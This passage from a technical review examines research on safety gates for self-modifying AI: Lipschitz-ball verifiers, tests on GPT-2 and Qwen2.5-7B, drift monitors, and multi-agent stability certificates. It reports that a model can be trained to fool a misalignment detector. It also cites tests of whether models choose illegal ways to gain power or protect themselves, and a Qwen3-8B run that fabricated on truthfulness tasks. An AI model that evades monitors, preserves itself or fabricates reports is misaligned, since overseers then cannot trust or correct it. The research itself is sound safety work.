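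The same argument works for any risk that shrinks like 1/n^p with p above 1, as long as the average of ℓ^α is finite for a large enough α. It fails for risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). Raising these to the power β makes their sum infinite, so Hölder's inequality no longer limits the total. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both requirements. It does for the two bell curves, so the requirements are compatible in principle.

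For this reason, the more useful result is a ceiling for a limited number of steps. If the δₙ add up to B over N steps, the best classifier spreads the risk evenly and accepts at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes on average. Here Δ is the distance between the centres of the bell curves in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the ceiling is 87. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a *sound* verifier, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe change.

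### Why 87 and 500,000 are hard to compare

The ceiling depends heavily on Δ. The next table shows the results of Scrivens's formula for other values of Δ, again with a million steps and B = 1. The middle column gives the classifier's error rate when it makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

| Separation Δ | Error rate | Ceiling on accepted safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 31% | 87 |
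| 2 | 16% | 2,950 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 39,800 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 597,000 |

The figure of 87 is for a classifier that is wrong almost a third of the time. One with an error rate of 0.6% could accept more than 500,000 safe changes. But such classifiers may be hard to build. In three simulated control tasks, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091, at which a classifier does little better than guessing.

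The model also leaves out how often the system proposes unsafe changes, because δₙ is the probability of accepting a change given that it is unsafe. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, and the designers tolerate an average of one accepted unsafe change in a million steps. Then δₙ can be 0.001 instead of 0.000001, and the ceiling for Δ = 1 rises from 87 to about 18,300. But B = 1 is a generous budget for a system that proposes mostly unsafe changes. With B = 0.01, the ceiling for Δ = 1 falls to 2.

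The most important assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any feature found in safe changes can also occur in unsafe ones. Scrivens's verifier avoids this overlap by using the distance between a version's parameters and those of a known safe version, θ₀. Suppose θ₀ is safe with a margin m, such as a robot's smallest distance from any obstacle. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the effect of the parameters on the robot's path, every version within a distance m/L of θ₀ is safe, and the verifier accepts exactly these versions.

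This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, but the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem requires safe and unsafe changes to overlap at every distance from θ₀, and all the changes inside the ball are safe. The theorem would not apply to a classifier that used the same distance either. The result is therefore better read as a limit on gates with poor information than on classification in general.

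The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all proposals, which it does only if the proposed changes are small enough. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), the ball for a simulated robot accepted about half of random changes with a typical size of 0.00033 per parameter. The classifiers evaluated changes of size 0.01, about 30 times larger, and at that size the ball accepts fewer than one in a million. In a direct comparison over 200 steps, the ball accepted none, while a shield that fully simulated every proposal accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones.

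The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of progress, because a system can make infinitely many changes without leaving the ball. Guided optimisation inside one ball improved the robot's performance by only about 3%.

To move beyond the ball, Scrivens fully checks a version inside it, draws a new ball around that version, and repeats. Over ten balls, this improved the same robot's performance by about 10%. On a simulated arm without obstacles, the margin grew as the arm improved. In a representative run with obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, the balls shrank with it, and progress almost stopped. In one of five runs with obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. A correct margin and Lipschitz constant would have made this impossible, but the constant was an estimate.

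### Tests on language models

For small robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates Lipschitz constants that are proven upper bounds. For language models, Scrivens calls the guarantee of zero false acceptances "conditional", because it holds only if an estimated constant is high enough. Scrivens estimates this constant by changing the parameters in a sample of directions, measuring the effects and multiplying the largest by a safety factor of 5. Sampling can miss a direction with a much larger effect. For the small controllers, the proven bound was between 7 and 769 times the sampled estimate. The true constant lies somewhere below the proven bound, so a factor of 5 could be too small, but these ratios do not prove that it is.

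The first test used GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A version of the model counted as "safe" if its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. This tests whether the model still works and has little to do with harm. All 50 sampled versions inside the ball passed, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of such versions would fail.

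The test is also weak evidence for the Lipschitz estimate, L = 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, that estimate gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Eight of 100 versions outside the capped radius were unsafe. If any of those eight was within 97 of the starting point, the estimate of L was too low.

The second test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, by adjusting about 1.26 million of them over 200 steps. Of these steps, 158 stayed within the ball and were accepted. The other 42 triggered a full check, in which the model had to respond safely to ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every check, and each pass allowed a new ball to be constructed.

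Scrivens then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball accepted 151 steps, almost as many as before, but the full check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined. The final model scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe. A sound gate that starts from a safe version can never end with an unsafe one, so at least one of the guarantee's conditions must have failed. The result therefore supports a less favourable reading than Scrivens's conclusion that the mechanism works whatever safety check the designers choose.

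The score itself is a likely problem. A count of prompts passed has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can make the model fail one more prompt. The published radius calculation also uses a margin of 1.0, although a drop of 0.02 was enough to make the final model unsafe.

### Does alignment drift?

Gating modifications is easier if ordinary modifications tend to leave a system as safe as before. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) describes the opposite possibility, the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*, which states that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

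According to the argument, alignment is like the heat in a warm pot, a very specific arrangement that random changes tend to destroy. Developers can remove versions that fail a test, but this leaves the versions whose misalignment the test misses. Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection, which is that misalignment that escapes detection is a specific arrangement too. Drift towards it therefore requires that there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and that training can move from one to the other without a loss of performance. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether either condition holds.

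In the first simulation, 10,000 agents each have some chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and the developers replace the misaligned agents they can detect. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, so the expected time until a surviving agent drifts grows in proportion to the number of steps. The rate of drift therefore falls roughly like 1/k at step k, but the sum of these rates keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a lasting guarantee, the rate would have to fall faster, for example like 1/k².

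In the second simulation, a model is trained to score well on a misalignment detector. Each time the detector reports a problem, training makes the model slightly more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable. Small random pushes towards misalignment can then build up undetected. The drift stays limited if fooling the detector also makes the model worse at its task. A certificate whose value came from such a detector would have the same weakness, since training could lower the reported risk without lowering the real risk.

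The evidence from real models is mixed. Clymer and colleagues cite a study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed some of a model's alignment training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appeared mostly benign, even though it had no training to be harmless or honest. In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues trained two models on ordinary instructions and then tested whether the models would choose illegal ways to gain power or protect themselves. LLaMA-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which does not fit steady drift. They consider the hypothesis probably false for current models and leave it open for more capable ones.

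### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a *Goal Drift Index* to detect such changes. It compares a model's current answer with its first answer and combines four differences:

- meaning, with a weight of 0.38;
- the statistical distribution of recent answers, with 0.29;
- structure, such as length and formatting, with 0.21;
- vocabulary, with 0.12.

The test used Qwen3-8B on 189 programming, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. The model revised its answers for up to 20 rounds, and a drift index above 0.44 counted as excessive. Scores rose by 18% in programming, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness, and the drift index averaged 0.335. The model broke the rules set for the truthfulness tasks 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications. It had no violations in programming or mathematics.

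The model only received feedback in its prompt and tried again, with no change to its weights, although the study calls this recursive self-improvement. The study also gives inconsistent convergence rates, 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another.

The index measures how different an answer is, not how harmful it is. Correcting a serious mistake can raise the index, and a model that was misaligned from the start can score near zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

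The index is not a certificate either. It starts at zero, because the first answer does not differ from itself, and must rise as soon as the answer changes. From an average of 0.335, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding the 0.44 limit is at most 76%. A low reading is useful information about past rounds, but it does not bound later ones.

### Several models that adapt together

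A group of models may be unstable even if each one is stable by itself, like the two policies that each bring a system to rest but together make it grow without limit. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, studies this problem in a simplified model. A vector represents each AI system's deviation from a reference point. On its own, each deviation shrinks at a rate α, apart from random noise. When the shared target is zero, each system is also pushed, with strength γ, opposite to a weighted average of the others' deviations.

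Suppose five systems form a star, with one hub connected to four others, and α is 0.1. If the hub's deviation is +1 and the others' are −1, their influence on each other pushes all five further from zero. At γ = 0.2, this push is twice as strong as the pull back toward zero, so the deviations double about every seven time units. The same five systems remain stable at γ = 0.2 if each is connected equally to all the others.

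In general, the group is stable as long as γ is below α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix of influences. For five systems with α = 0.1, the limit on γ is 0.40 if all are connected equally, 0.124 in a ring and 0.10 in a star. Nagaraj's Lyapunov function, half the sum of the squared deviations, certifies the star only up to γ = 0.08.

In a second result from the paper, ten systems that do not influence each other all receive the same small hidden push. None of the ten individual monitors raises an alarm, but a monitor of their total does. The push raises each system's average score by the same percentage as the total. The joint monitor reacts because its threshold is closer to the normal level, while the individual monitors raise an alarm only when a score has doubled. Pooling still helps, because random fluctuations partly cancel and a joint monitor can therefore use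 a tighter threshold.

Nagaraj does not claim that the vectors are the full weights of real models. The equations pull each system towards zero, and a language model with all its weights at zero would be useless. The vectors could instead describe a small set of adjustable parameters or some summary of behaviour. The paper's simulations test the equations, not trained networks, so it remains unknown whether real models influence each other this way.

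Systems with many parts are also hard to certify directly. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* bounds the reliability of several components without assuming that they fail independently, but its linear program has 2^m variables for m components. Its examples have at most four components, and a system with fifty would require about 10^15 variables.

### Does undecidability rule this out?

Some researchers argue that no method can work. *Rice's theorem* states that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to self-modification. If a rule for self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide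 for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem is sound, but this conclusion does not follow from it. Even if no algorithm can decide the question for all programs, a proof about a particular one may still be possible. Suppose a system consists of an inner program and a fixed filter, which compares every output with a list of forbidden actions and replaces any match with "do nothing". The inner program can be any program, and it can rewrite itself forever, so no algorithm can predict in general what it will try to do. The complete system still provably never takes a forbidden action, because every output passes through the filter and the inner program cannot change the filter.

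The example works because the inner program cannot alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a sacrifice of generality, and lists shielding among the methods that make one. That is fair, but the inner program can still learn new mathematics, adopt new strategies and replace all its own code. The harder problem is writing the list, since many harms do not correspond to any single recognisable action.

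A verifier can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown", as the learner-verifier loop already does. For self-modification, the system would have to supply a proof with each proposed change, and the gate would reject any change without one. This would block some safe changes, but no unsafe change would pass as long as the proof's assumptions held. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. The checker can stay small and fixed while the systems that write the proofs become more capable.

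*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that above a certain level of complexity, checking whether an AI system's error rate is below a threshold is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. It also shows that safe policies are an extremely small fraction of all possible policies. Both results matter much less when developers design a policy to be verifiable than when they choose one at random and then try to verify it. Correct sorting programs are also a tiny fraction of all programs, yet programmers can write them and prove them correct because they design them with the proof in mind. Žikelić and colleagues did the same on a small scale when they trained policies together with their certificates.
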